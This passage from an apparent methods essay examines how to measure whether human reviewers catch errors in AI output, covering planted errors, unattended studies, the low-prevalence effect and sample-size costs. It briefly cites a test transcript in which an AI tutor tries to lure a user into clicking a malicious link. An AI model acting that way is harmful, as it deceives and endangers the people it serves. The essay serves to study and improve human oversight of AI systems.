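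Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each review went wrong, which a record of approvals could not have shown. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks the extra work was only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 tasks, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They failed to recognise what that evidence meant in five of these, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. An approve-or-reject test would probably have counted those four as catches.

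A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more careful. When a silent defect came immediately after one, participants fixed 12 out of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 out of 11 (9%). The researchers call this suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people and the tasks differed. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. These add up to 13 fixes, but the overall rate of 40% for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14. If the missing fix came from the six people, their rate doubles to 18% and the difference is no longer significant on a simple test.

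Participants also improved between rounds, from 28% to 51%, but they had seen their results in between. One said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap". Practice may explain the improvement, but an experiment that reveals its seeded errors halfway through could also measure how people behave when they expect to be tricked.

Participants in the study wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing, but these sensors added little. The watch data did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Some eye movements did at first, but among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, those differences mostly disappeared and one reversed. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movements did not distinguish them either.

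Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were useful for comparing tasks done by the same person, but not for comparing different people.

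This is encouraging for unattended experiments, because an ordinary web page can record time, typing and self-ratings, whereas someone had to fit and calibrate the glasses. Explaining why people missed defects is harder to automate. One researcher coded all the participants' messages to the agent by hand, and a second coded about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

### When the right answer is unclear

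The tasks in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* were closer to everyday requests, and it was harder to say what counted as an error. Its three studies were all attended and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and works with files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the agent to run three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. These error rates reflect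 the combined performance of the person and the agent, so they don't show how often people catch the agent's errors.

The aquarium charged different prices on different days. The three people who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. In the recipe task, one of the three also noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes, and thought that was "probably good enough". A program that compared the result with a fixed answer would have scored this as a missed error, although the participant had seen the problem and accepted it.

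The second study compared three types of summary of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. For each type, participants judged two wrong outputs and one correct output. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages, and d′ and c include the correction for small numbers.

| Design | Right verdicts on wrong outputs | Mistaken verdicts on correct outputs | d′ | c |
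|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 2.14 | 0.70 |

Participants caught more of the wrong outputs with the text with links than with the flowchart, but they also misjudged more of the correct ones, and d′ is nearly the same for both designs. The checklist seems to have improved people's judgment, although each design had its own tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier.

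Participants in this study could answer yes, no or "insufficient information". During the sessions, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer to several tasks, and one researcher decided which tasks these were before the analysis. The percentages in the table are therefore only roughly equivalent to catch rates and false rejection rates.

In the third study, participants could judge each output only with a yes or no. The study compared a new display, based on the checklist, with the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Participants gave the right verdict on 35 of 48 outputs with the ordinary record (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the new display (77.1%). The paper's subgroup averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs in both conditions. The whole gain came from correct outputs. Participants rejected two of these with the ordinary record and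 none with the new display.

With the new display, people who caught an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed one were more confident that the output was correct (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale). Calculated from these counts, d′ would rise from about 1.4 to about 2.2, which would look like a great improvement in oversight even though people caught no more errors. With so few outputs, it is safer to report the two rates and the counts behind them.

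### What a machine can score alone

A program can score a review automatically if the researchers have settled the right answer in advance and the reviewer responds with a single decision. The invoice test meets both conditions, as do checking an emissions figure against a table and refusing a plainly dangerous command. A program can also plant the errors. Peh and colleagues first asked a language model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, but it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which would have given the error away. They now use code to insert the error after the model has replied.

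Reviewers at work often have the further option of asking someone else. Peh and colleagues consider this the right response when something looks doubtful but breaks no written rule. An experiment can offer a third button for it, provided the researchers decide beforehand which items call for it.

Open-ended correction is harder to score. If a reviewer repairs the billing program, an automatic test can check whether a charge and an equal refund now cancel out, but it will miss any damage the reviewer has done to parts that no test covers. A rewritten report may have no automatic test. Peh and colleagues divide this kind of work into yes-or-no points. An AI marks these and refers doubtful ones to a person, whose rulings then apply to later cases. They also recommend that the marking AI come from a different model family than the AI that drafted the work, because language models tend to favour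 their own text. This reduces the human work considerably, but somebody still has to write the marking key and settle the doubtful cases.

Disputed criteria are a problem even when the reviewer only presses a button. Researchers could give the aquarium task one right answer, and so make it scorable, by specifying that the family visits on four Saturdays and lives outside Washington State. But participants would then no longer have to notice that the agent had made those assumptions for them. Only a few people in the first study noticed this.

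## Whether a fixed script gives every participant the same experiment

Once researchers have settled the right answers, a machine can give everyone the same instructions and the same items. Berg and colleagues counted this uniformity among the main advantages of the kiosk. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people react to robots that offer them free gifts, makes a similar case for online experiments. The argument has three premises:

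1. Every participant gets the same recording or text.
2. This removes differences between experimenters, some of whom explain a task better than others.
3. Without those differences, the groups in a study are easier to compare.

A fixed script removes differences between experimenters fairly well. But participants can still do different things because they misunderstand the script, take part at different times or see different AI output.

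### What a recording removes

Differences between experimenters can add scatter to results or bias a comparison. Suppose Maria explains a task better than Tom. If each runs half the sessions in every group, the difference adds scatter but favours no group. If Maria runs most of the silent sessions and Tom most of the noisy ones, the comparison is biased. Playing every participant the same recorded explanation prevents both problems.

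The benefit of reduced scatter depends on how much experimenters differ. Suppose catch rates vary between participants with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and differences between experimenters add a standard deviation of 5. Variances add, so the overall standard deviation is √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6 points. Using a recording is inexpensive and lowers it to 20, so researchers need only about 6% fewer participants for the same precision.

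A summary of the UCI group's research grant, CPS-VO's *Unattended/Automated Studies of Effects of Auditory Distractions on Users Performing Security-Critical Tasks*, claims that automation "avoids any potential experimenter bias". This is too strong, because the researchers still wrote the script and decided afterwards whose data to discard, partly from video that would also have shown them which light each participant had.

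A recording can also hide a confusing sentence, because people in every group hear it and nothing in the results would identify it. If several experimenters had given the instructions live, differences between their sessions might have revealed the problem. Researchers could restore this check by recording two or three versions of the instructions and assigning them at random.

### People who regraded the tests

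People given identical instructions may still understand the task differently. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. Each participant had a printed sample solution and 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 student answers. The instructions explained that university rules required a person to oversee the system and identify possible errors.

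Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, but they had less than 15 seconds per answer, which was far too little time. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the AI, but said that the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. On reflection, some participants suggested concentrating on answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others suggested looking for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, or picking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

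Some of this variety was deliberate, because the instructions also invited participants to think about different approaches. But it would be a problem in a study that measures catch rates. Suppose that eight of the 82 marks are wrong, spread evenly. Someone who spends 40 seconds regrading each answer gets through 30 of them and sees about three of the errors. Even if they catch all of those, their catch rate will be about 37%. Someone who checks only the answers with full marks may find every mark that is too generous and none that is too strict. In both cases, the catch rate would mostly reflect which answers the person chose to read.

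The workshops were in person, so a moderator could have corrected misunderstandings. In an unattended experiment, the program has to do this. For example, it could start with a few practice items and explain any mistakes, or ask participants to describe their task before they begin. It could also record which items participants open, so that researchers can distinguish errors they looked at and missed from errors they never reached.

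The screen can also change how people understand the job. Two of the four groups in the workshops designed an interface with no accept-or-reject decision for each test, only a button to finish, to avoid slipping back into grading. The invoice test, by contrast, has two buttons that push people to judge every total. This design suits a company whose reviewers must approve each invoice, but not one whose reviewers choose what to check.

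### The control group that may have served twice

A script may work the same way for everyone in one round of sessions but differently in the next, and the UCI studies probably compared people from different rounds. An early version of the sound study, *User Errors in the Performance of Security Critical Tasks* (Kaczmarek, Sy and colleagues, 2014), reports 125 people and no circular saw. The later version has the same counts for the other groups, plus 22 people who heard the saw. Few or no new people were signing up by the time of the early version, so the researchers probably ran the saw group later and compared it with a silent group that had already finished.

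The light study may involve a larger overlap. The two Bluetooth papers report 147 and 169 people, or 316 in total. In a combined article in 2017, the group added one more sound condition, yet reported only 296 people. The total fits exactly if the researchers reused the 40 silent controls from the sound study among the 47 controls in the light study, and if the new condition had 20 people:

147 + 169 − 40 + 20 = 296

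The project poster by Berg and colleagues lists 21 people for the extra sound, which would bring the total to 297, so the figures match only if one person was left out of the count.

Another possible explanation is that all 47 controls were new and the combined article left out the original 40, which would also give a total of 296. The details of the two studies help to compare these explanations.

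| | Sound study | Light study |
|---|---|---|
| People in the results | 147 | 169 |
| Controls who paired / failed | 27 / 13 | 32 / 15 |
| Mean time of successful controls | 34.4 seconds | 34.5 seconds |
| Standard deviation of those times | 13.78 seconds | 11.93 seconds |
| Time limit | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Recruitment | Posters | Posters, emails, fliers and lecturers |
| People who came in groups | All discarded | First person kept |

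The average times suggest that the researchers reused the controls. The averages of two separate groups of this size would fall within a tenth of a second of each other only about one time in forty.

The standard deviations suggest the opposite. Adding people to a group can never reduce the sum of squared deviations from the group's average. For the 27 successful controls in the sound study, this sum is 26 × 13.78², or about 4,940. The 32 in the light study should include those 27, yet their sum is smaller, at 31 × 11.93², or about 4,410. So the groups were separate, the researchers changed or dropped some of the old times, or a printed figure is wrong. A misprint is quite possible, since these papers contain other numerical errors.

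The reuse is therefore an inference, and it is less certain than it would seem from the headcounts alone. Kaczmarek's dissertation abstract describes the experiments as one series but gives no headcounts. The kiosk logged every session, so the logs should show whether the reuse happened.

On either explanation, the poster compares people from different rounds, because it uses one control group for all the sounds and lights. The recording also differed between rounds, since the later version included an instruction to come alone. If the researchers reused the controls, the people who saw lights had an extra minute to finish, and the lights may have caused more failures than the figures show. Reuse might also help explain why nearly everyone under the coloured lights was so much slower than the controls. For example, the program might have started its timer at a different point in the later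 study. This is speculation, but a control group from the same weeks would have ruled it out.

A company could easily make the same mistake with the invoice test. Suppose it tests its old review screen in spring and a new one in autumn, and the catch rate rises from 50% to 60%. The new screen may be better, or the autumn reviewers may have been more experienced. To tell these explanations apart, the company needs to test both screens in autumn and assign reviewers to them at random.

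### Fixed errors and live AI

In a study of human oversight, the AI's output also has to be comparable between participants, which researchers can ensure by preparing it in advance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten examples of an AI tool drawing diagrams from written prompts. They randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five errors, in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

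The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Because the researchers controlled the errors, they could conclude that the errors lowered the bids. With a live tool, the people who saw the most errors might also have written the worst prompts.

The bids measure how willing people are to rely on the AI, not whether they catch its errors. The method also left out much of ordinary use. Participants saw the results of someone else's prompts, and when they wrote their own, the researchers withheld the results until the end so that nobody could learn from them. At work, people learn from the AI's results all the time, and they can ask it to explain or try again.

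A live AI allows for this, but then participants face different tests. Most attempts at the aquarium task, for example, ended with a wrong result, but the two that didn't may have contained no error to catch. A live AI may also make an obvious mistake for one person and a subtle one for another. Somebody has to check every output afterwards to find out what each participant faced, and the provider may update the model halfway through the study.

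Researchers can combine the two approaches by planting errors in a live session, as Anthropic did with its testers and Peh and colleagues do with job candidates. This keeps most of the interaction and gives the researchers a known error to score. Participants can still get different experiments if they ask the AI about the suspicious passage, because the AI might admit the mistake to one person and defend it to another. Researchers could also script the AI's answer, though people will phrase the question in unexpected ways.

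For studies that need only an approve-or-reject decision, fixed output is probably better. Each participant can receive a random selection from a large set of prepared items, so the result depends less on a few particular errors. When reviewers converse with the AI as part of the job, as in coding, a live AI with planted errors is more realistic and worth the extra checking.

An AI could also take over the experimenter's job of answering questions. *Talking Surveys* (2025) examines realistic, AI-driven talking characters as survey interviewers. They are meant to restore some of the interaction that studies without a human moderator lack, since bored participants often give careless answers. At the UCI kiosk, such a character could have helped a confused student find the Bluetooth menu.

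An AI guide would bring back some of the variation that different experimenters introduce, because two participants who ask the same question in different words may get different advice. The guide might also hint at which outputs are wrong. In a study of how far people trust AI, a friendly and competent AI guide could itself raise their trust. A fixed set of answers to common questions would avoid most of these problems, and the program could record who opened which answer.

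### Comparisons of attended and unattended studies

Kaczmarek and colleagues defended their method by citing three earlier comparisons that found similar results across settings. By their description, only one, Riva and colleagues (2003), clearly compares an unattended study with an attended one. It gave people questionnaires online without an experimenter and offline with one. Questionnaires usually ask people about themselves, so similar answers are weak evidence about whether people would notice a mistake. Lazem and Gracanin (2010) repeated two classic social psychology experiments in the virtual world Second Life, with an avatar as the experimenter. If a person controlled the avatar live, that study was attended.

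The third comparison is more informative, and its results were less uniform than the UCI papers suggest. *Physical or Virtual Presence of the Experimenter* (Ollesch, Heineken and Schulte, 2006) reports three psychology experiments run online, in laboratory rooms and in public rest areas on a campus. In the laboratory and on campus, the experimenter either gave the instructions aloud or sat in silence while the computer gave them. Online, the experimenter was "virtually present". The researchers concluded that the results of all three experiments were equally valid and precise across the settings.

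However, the way the experimenter was present affected how well participants wrote detailed reports, though not how well they responded quickly or recalled things. People also did worse in some respects in the campus rest areas than in the laboratory or online. *What if someone is watching?*, a blog post about the study, adds that they remembered fewer words in the rest areas, and that people online described short videos more fully than those in the other two settings. The fuller descriptions favour unattended studies, but the poorer recall suggests that recall might also suffer at the kiosk, which stood in a public part of a campus too, although in a quiet corner.

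Moving an experiment from a laboratory to people's homes changes several things at once, including the equipment, surroundings and supervision. Sauter, Stefani and Mack describe a better design by Semmelmann and Weigelt (2017), who ran standard psychology tasks with conventional laboratory software, with an online version in the laboratory, and with the online version at home. If the two laboratory versions give different results, the software is the likely cause. If the online version gives different results at home than in the laboratory, the cause is more likely to be the surroundings, the supervision or the participants' own equipment. Every task replicated in all three settings except priming, in which one stimulus affects the response to the next. Semmelmann and Weigelt attributed that failure to low statistical power after excluding many participants.

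*Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024) compares a language-production experiment run in a laboratory with the same experiment run online. The online data were more variable, and the results suggest that effect size may depend on the setting. Researchers might need drastically more participants online, which removes much of the saving if a person has to process each response by hand. This would matter for oversight studies in which people rewrite the AI's work, but much less for the invoice test.

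None of these comparisons measured how often people catch planted errors in AI output. The closest parallels are tasks that require people to search, compare or explain, and the agreement on those tasks is weaker than the usual summary implies.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers often use earlier comparisons to justify ignoring the setting. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) defends its online experiments by citing work that found "no discernible difference" between online and in-person data. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) pools 64 students from a physical laboratory with 88 from a virtual one because their results did not differ significantly. But the two laboratories were at different universities, so a difference between the students could have cancelled out a difference between the settings. Participants also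 saw one another's choices, so the results provide less independent evidence than 152 people choosing separately would.

Even without these problems, a non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small. Imagine that 40 people review an AI output with an experimenter present and 20 of them catch the error, while 14 of another 40 catch it unattended. The gap of 15 percentage points is not significant (p is about 0.17), but the 90% confidence interval runs from 3 points in favour of the unattended group to 33 points in favour of the attended group, so the results are compatible with no difference and with a very large one.

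An equivalence test addresses this by reversing the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin, δ, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the true difference is above −δ and whether it is below +δ. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval,

d ± 1.645 × SE,

lies between −δ and +δ. Here d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, a measure of how much d would vary from study to study by chance. With a margin of 10 points, the imaginary study of 80 people fails easily.

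The diagram study shows how much the choice of equivalence margin matters. Anthis and colleagues found that bids differed by only about one cent between people who had seen errors on simple diagrams and people who had seen them on complex ones. The difference was not significant, with a confidence interval of roughly −1 to +3 cents. The two kinds of error would count as equivalent under the 5-cent margin that the researchers had set in advance for two other comparisons. But 5 cents is nearly as much as bids fell when the number of errors rose from one to five, so almost any effect in the study would fit within a margin that wide.

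For error detection, the equivalence margin should depend on what a company would do with the result. If it would accept a reviewer who catches 50% of errors but not one who catches 40%, a 10-point margin is already too wide. Even that margin requires about 430 people per setting for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, assuming that each person sees one error, about half of them catch it, and the settings are truly equal. A 5-point margin would require about 1,700.

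Some researchers may only want to know which of two review screens is better. An unattended study could answer that even if everyone in it were somewhat less careful, as long as the difference in catch rate between the screens is the same in both settings. Testing whether that difference matches takes more people, because it requires four groups and the comparison combines the chance variation of all four. With the same 10-point margin, the total rises from about 860 people to about 3,400.

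## How many participants rare errors require

A study of human oversight needs to be larger when errors are rare, whether they are the reviewers' or the AI's. If reviewers seldom miss a wrong output, a small study may not record a single miss. If the AI seldom produces a wrong output, participants in a realistic study spend most of their time on correct ones, which add nothing to the estimate of the catch rate.

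### What a small sample can rule out

The rule that Berg and colleagues quoted, no fatal errors among 40 users, sounds strict, but a fairly dangerous method could easily pass. If each user has a probability p of making a fatal error, the chance that none of the 40 does is (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

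The true rate of fatal errors could be as high as 7%, or one user in 14. A method with a 2% rate would pass the test 45% of the time. Researchers would need 299 people without an error to rule out a rate above 1%, and almost 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

Comparing two review screens usually takes more people. Suppose that each person judges one wrong output. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly

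n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates (or the two miss rates).

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Catch rate of 50% or 85% | 25 |
| Catch rate of 50% or 60% | 385 |
| Catch rate of 50% or 55% | 1,560 |
| Miss rate of 1% or 2% | 2,300 |

The target in both UCI pairing studies was 20 to 25 people per condition, because earlier pairing studies had found significant results with groups of that size. With groups this small, a study can reliably detect only very large effects, such as a new screen raising the catch rate from 50% to 85%.

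### One seeded error per person, or many

Showing each participant several wrong outputs would reduce the number of participants needed, but the first error may make them more careful with the rest, as visible failures seemed to do in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Kaczmarek and colleagues exposed each person to at most one distraction for this reason, and Anthropic showed each tester only one dangerous command. With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 12% to 16%. That is precise enough for most purposes, but few research groups could afford that many participants for every question they study.

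Repeated judgements by one person are also worth less than the same number from different people. Some people are better at this kind of task than others, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found with 158 students who searched for a rare letter T. Twenty judgements from a careless reviewer mostly repeat the information that this reviewer is careless. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

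design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of judgements per person and r is the correlation between judgements by the same person. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements they are worth. If m is 20 and r is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so one person's 20 judgements are worth about seven independent ones.

The table applies this to the comparison between catch rates of 50% and 60%, again with r at 0.1.

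| Wrong outputs per person | Worth in independent judgements | People per group | Wrong outputs judged per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 108 | 540 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 56 | 1,120 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 42 | 4,200 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few errors. One person's judgements can never be worth more than 1/r independent judgements, which is ten in this example, however many outputs that person judges. About five seeded errors per person may therefore be a sensible compromise when using only one would be too expensive. The value of r is a guess, though, and researchers should estimate it in a pilot study. If it were 0.3, twenty judgements by one person would be worth only three independent ones, and the study would need 129 people per group instead of 56.

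Researchers can avoid much of this loss by showing both screens to every participant, since differences between people then largely cancel out. But each person must then encounter at least two errors, and the first may make them more alert to the second.

Testing many people doesn't make up for testing only a few errors. If a thousand reviewers all see the same wrong invoice, the experiment gives a precise catch rate for that invoice, but not for other errors.

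### The low-prevalence effect

Planting many errors can also inflate the catch rate, however many participants there are, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated search of airport baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

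Later experiments found the same effect with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too, and suggests that habit sometimes plays a part. Someone who has pressed "absent" many times in a row may press it again too quickly. A reviewer with an approve button could easily develop the same habit.

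The effect matters because targets are often far more common in laboratory tasks than in real ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, while a standard laboratory search has a target in half of the displays.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (the criterion, c, shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity, d′, did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

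The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. It disappeared without this feedback in some experiments on road hazards and blood cells that Caruso and colleagues discuss. Reviewers of AI output rarely find out immediately whether they were right, so the shift may be weaker for them than in a typical laboratory search.

Two studies from 2026 support the idea that people's expectations matter. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. The students received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them how common cancerous cells would be. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

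Taking a majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate. If each reviewer is more likely to miss a target than to find it, a majority is even more likely to miss it. A company therefore can't rely on adding reviewers to solve the problem.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. The researchers measured errors on images of which 20% showed cancerous cells in both groups. They mixed in other images that came with feedback, of which 20% showed cancerous cells for one group and 50% for the other. People in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms.

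*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso et al., 2026) found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In the study, 226 people on Prolific classified 150 images of galaxies, which an AI system had passed on to humans, as smooth or not smooth. Participants received no feedback and did not know what proportion were smooth. They correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half of the images, and 62% when they made up nine in ten. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix, became uneasy after a run of identical answers, and switched answers when they should not have. This analysis was exploratory.

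The results are compatible if people adjust to how common they believe targets are. The students knew that cancerous cells were rare, while the galaxy participants had no reason to expect that nine in ten galaxies would be smooth. Someone who reviews an AI's work every day will probably learn that it is usually right, and so will be more like the students. A participant in a short online study may not learn this, and may even assume that researchers would only run a study with plenty of errors in it.

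Planting extra targets can also change how well people find the ordinary ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students search for a T or an O among similar letters. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and gave feedback on them, the students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets instead of 68.0%, with no significant rise in false alarms. In another experiment, the improvement did not extend to a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. By analogy, an invoice test full of wrong totals might make reviewers better at spotting wrong totals but no better at noticing when the AI has entered the wrong supplier.

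None of these four works varied how often an AI's recommendations were wrong, so applying their results to AI oversight is partly an inference. Experiments that do use AI recommendations often make a large share of them wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. These frequent errors gave the radiologists more reason for suspicion than a good product would. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, although by less than the improvement justified. The radiologists might therefore have missed a larger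 share of the errors if the AI had been wrong only once in a hundred cases.

### Half wrong in the study, one in a hundred at work

Suppose a company tests its invoice reviewers on a set in which half of the totals are wrong, and they miss 7% of the wrong ones. The deployed AI gets 1% of totals wrong, so 10,000 invoices would contain 100 wrong totals. Based on the test, the company would expect its reviewers to miss seven of them, but they will miss 30 if they respond to rarity as Wolfe's participants did.

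The change could be much larger even for a reviewer who makes no mistake in reasoning. Take someone with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as many right decisions as possible and considers a missed error no worse than a false rejection. In the formula for the best threshold from Peh and colleagues, β is 1 when half of the totals are wrong. The reviewer then catches 84% of the wrong totals and rejects 16% of the correct ones. When one total in a hundred is wrong, β is 99, and the best threshold rises by

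ln(99) / d′ ≈ 2.3 standard deviations.

The same person, with the same skill, now catches only about 10% of the wrong totals and rejects hardly any correct ones.

This is an extreme case. Missed errors usually do more harm than false rejections, and if they do 99 times as much, the best threshold does not move. But out of 1,000 invoices, a reviewer who kept the threshold from the study would catch eight of the ten wrong totals and reject 157 correct ones. Colleagues who had to recheck those would soon complain, and the reviewer would probably become less strict.

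A study with many errors can still give a reasonable estimate of d′, and so help show which of two screens makes errors easier to recognise. Its catch rate should not be applied to a workplace where errors are rare. To measure a realistic catch rate, the study has to make errors rare too, which takes many more people and judgements. If each person reviews 100 invoices, one of which is wrong, telling a catch rate of 50% from one of 60% takes 385 people and 38,500 judgements per group. If each person reviews 20 invoices, half of which are wrong, it takes 74 people and 1,480 judgements per group, with r at 0.1.

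Researchers could compromise by randomly assigning people to sets in which, say, 50%, 20% or 5% of the totals are wrong, and measuring how quickly the catch rate falls as errors get rarer. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew roughly linearly with the gap in prevalence. But most of the rare-target conditions in their data had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%, so it would be risky to extend the line to an AI that errs once in a thousand outputs.

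### Where hundreds of participants would come from

The UCI kiosk could take only one person at a time, but with sessions of at most ten minutes, it could have handled 144 people a day. The light study attracted 169 in five months, so the kiosk was idle more than 99% of the time. At that rate, recruiting the 770 people needed to compare catch rates of 50% and 60% would have taken almost two years, and the researchers were already running out of students. A kiosk could reach that number only in a place with a steady supply of new people, such as an airport.

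An online experiment can run many sessions at once and recruit from many countries, but it loses some participants after recruiting them. Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people and excluded 74 for leaving the browser tab more than once. Including them would hardly have changed the results, but a team that plans to apply such a rule has to recruit about a third more people than it needs.

Specialists are also harder to find online. The mammogram experiment had 27 radiologists, and the coding study had 36 participants. Studies this small still have considerable influence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the coding study in its discussion of human oversight. It also cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

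Seeding one error per person uses up a pool of specialists especially quickly. Participants who learn that an output was wrong on purpose are no longer unsuspecting, and others in a small profession may hear about the seeded errors before the study ends.

### The complementarity study and the price of a judgement

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a large online study requires and how much it can still leave uncertain. The researchers tested whether people and an AI system together would answer more questions correctly than either alone. Their 1,886 questions covered science, factual research, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be acting deceptively. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them all, and 424 people on Prolific answered them without seeing its answers. A program then chose the human or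 the AI answer to each question based on how confident each had been.

On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. Combining the two gave 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone, or about four questions.

Xu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,500 questions, based on an earlier study in which the combination improved on the AI by 1.6 points. But they set aside some questions to tune the method, dropped others that were too easy for the AI, and found a smaller improvement than they had assumed. They estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the combination helps. More usefully, the study found that people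 were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers could not have improved on the AI by more than 8.9 points.

Another 46 participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions on which it was least confident. It was wrong on 76 of these 122 test questions. When it was right, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change, although the confidence interval allows for a gain of nearly 13 points. People adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. Its high error rate should have made them suspicious if they had noticed it, but the questions were hard, and many participants may not have been able to tell.

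A third group answered smaller questions that the AI had made by dividing up the original ones. This helped with some factual research but failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. The AI that divided the task wrote ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

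The 424 people in the main group answered 18 questions each on average, in about 53 minutes, for £15 an hour. They were paid £13.37 per person, or 74 pence per judgement, which comes to about £5,700 before the platform's fees. At the same pay and session length, telling a 50% catch rate from a 60% one would cost about £10,300 with one wrong output per person, or about £1,550 with 18 wrong outputs per person and r at 0.1. Telling a 1% miss rate from a 2% one would cost over £60,000 with one wrong output per person. Shorter sessions would be cheaper, but Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked, so a short session may overstate how well people catch errors.

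The price depends mostly on how long each judgement takes. Pesenti and colleagues paid £1.20 for 150 quick judgements, which is less than a penny each even with bonuses for the best performers. Checking an invoice total might take 20 seconds, or about 8 pence at £15 an hour. At that rate, a test with two groups of 385 people and one wrong total in a hundred would cost about £6,400. Testing at a realistic error rate is therefore affordable for tasks this quick. At 74 pence per judgement, the same test would cost about £57,000.

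## Attention when nobody is watching

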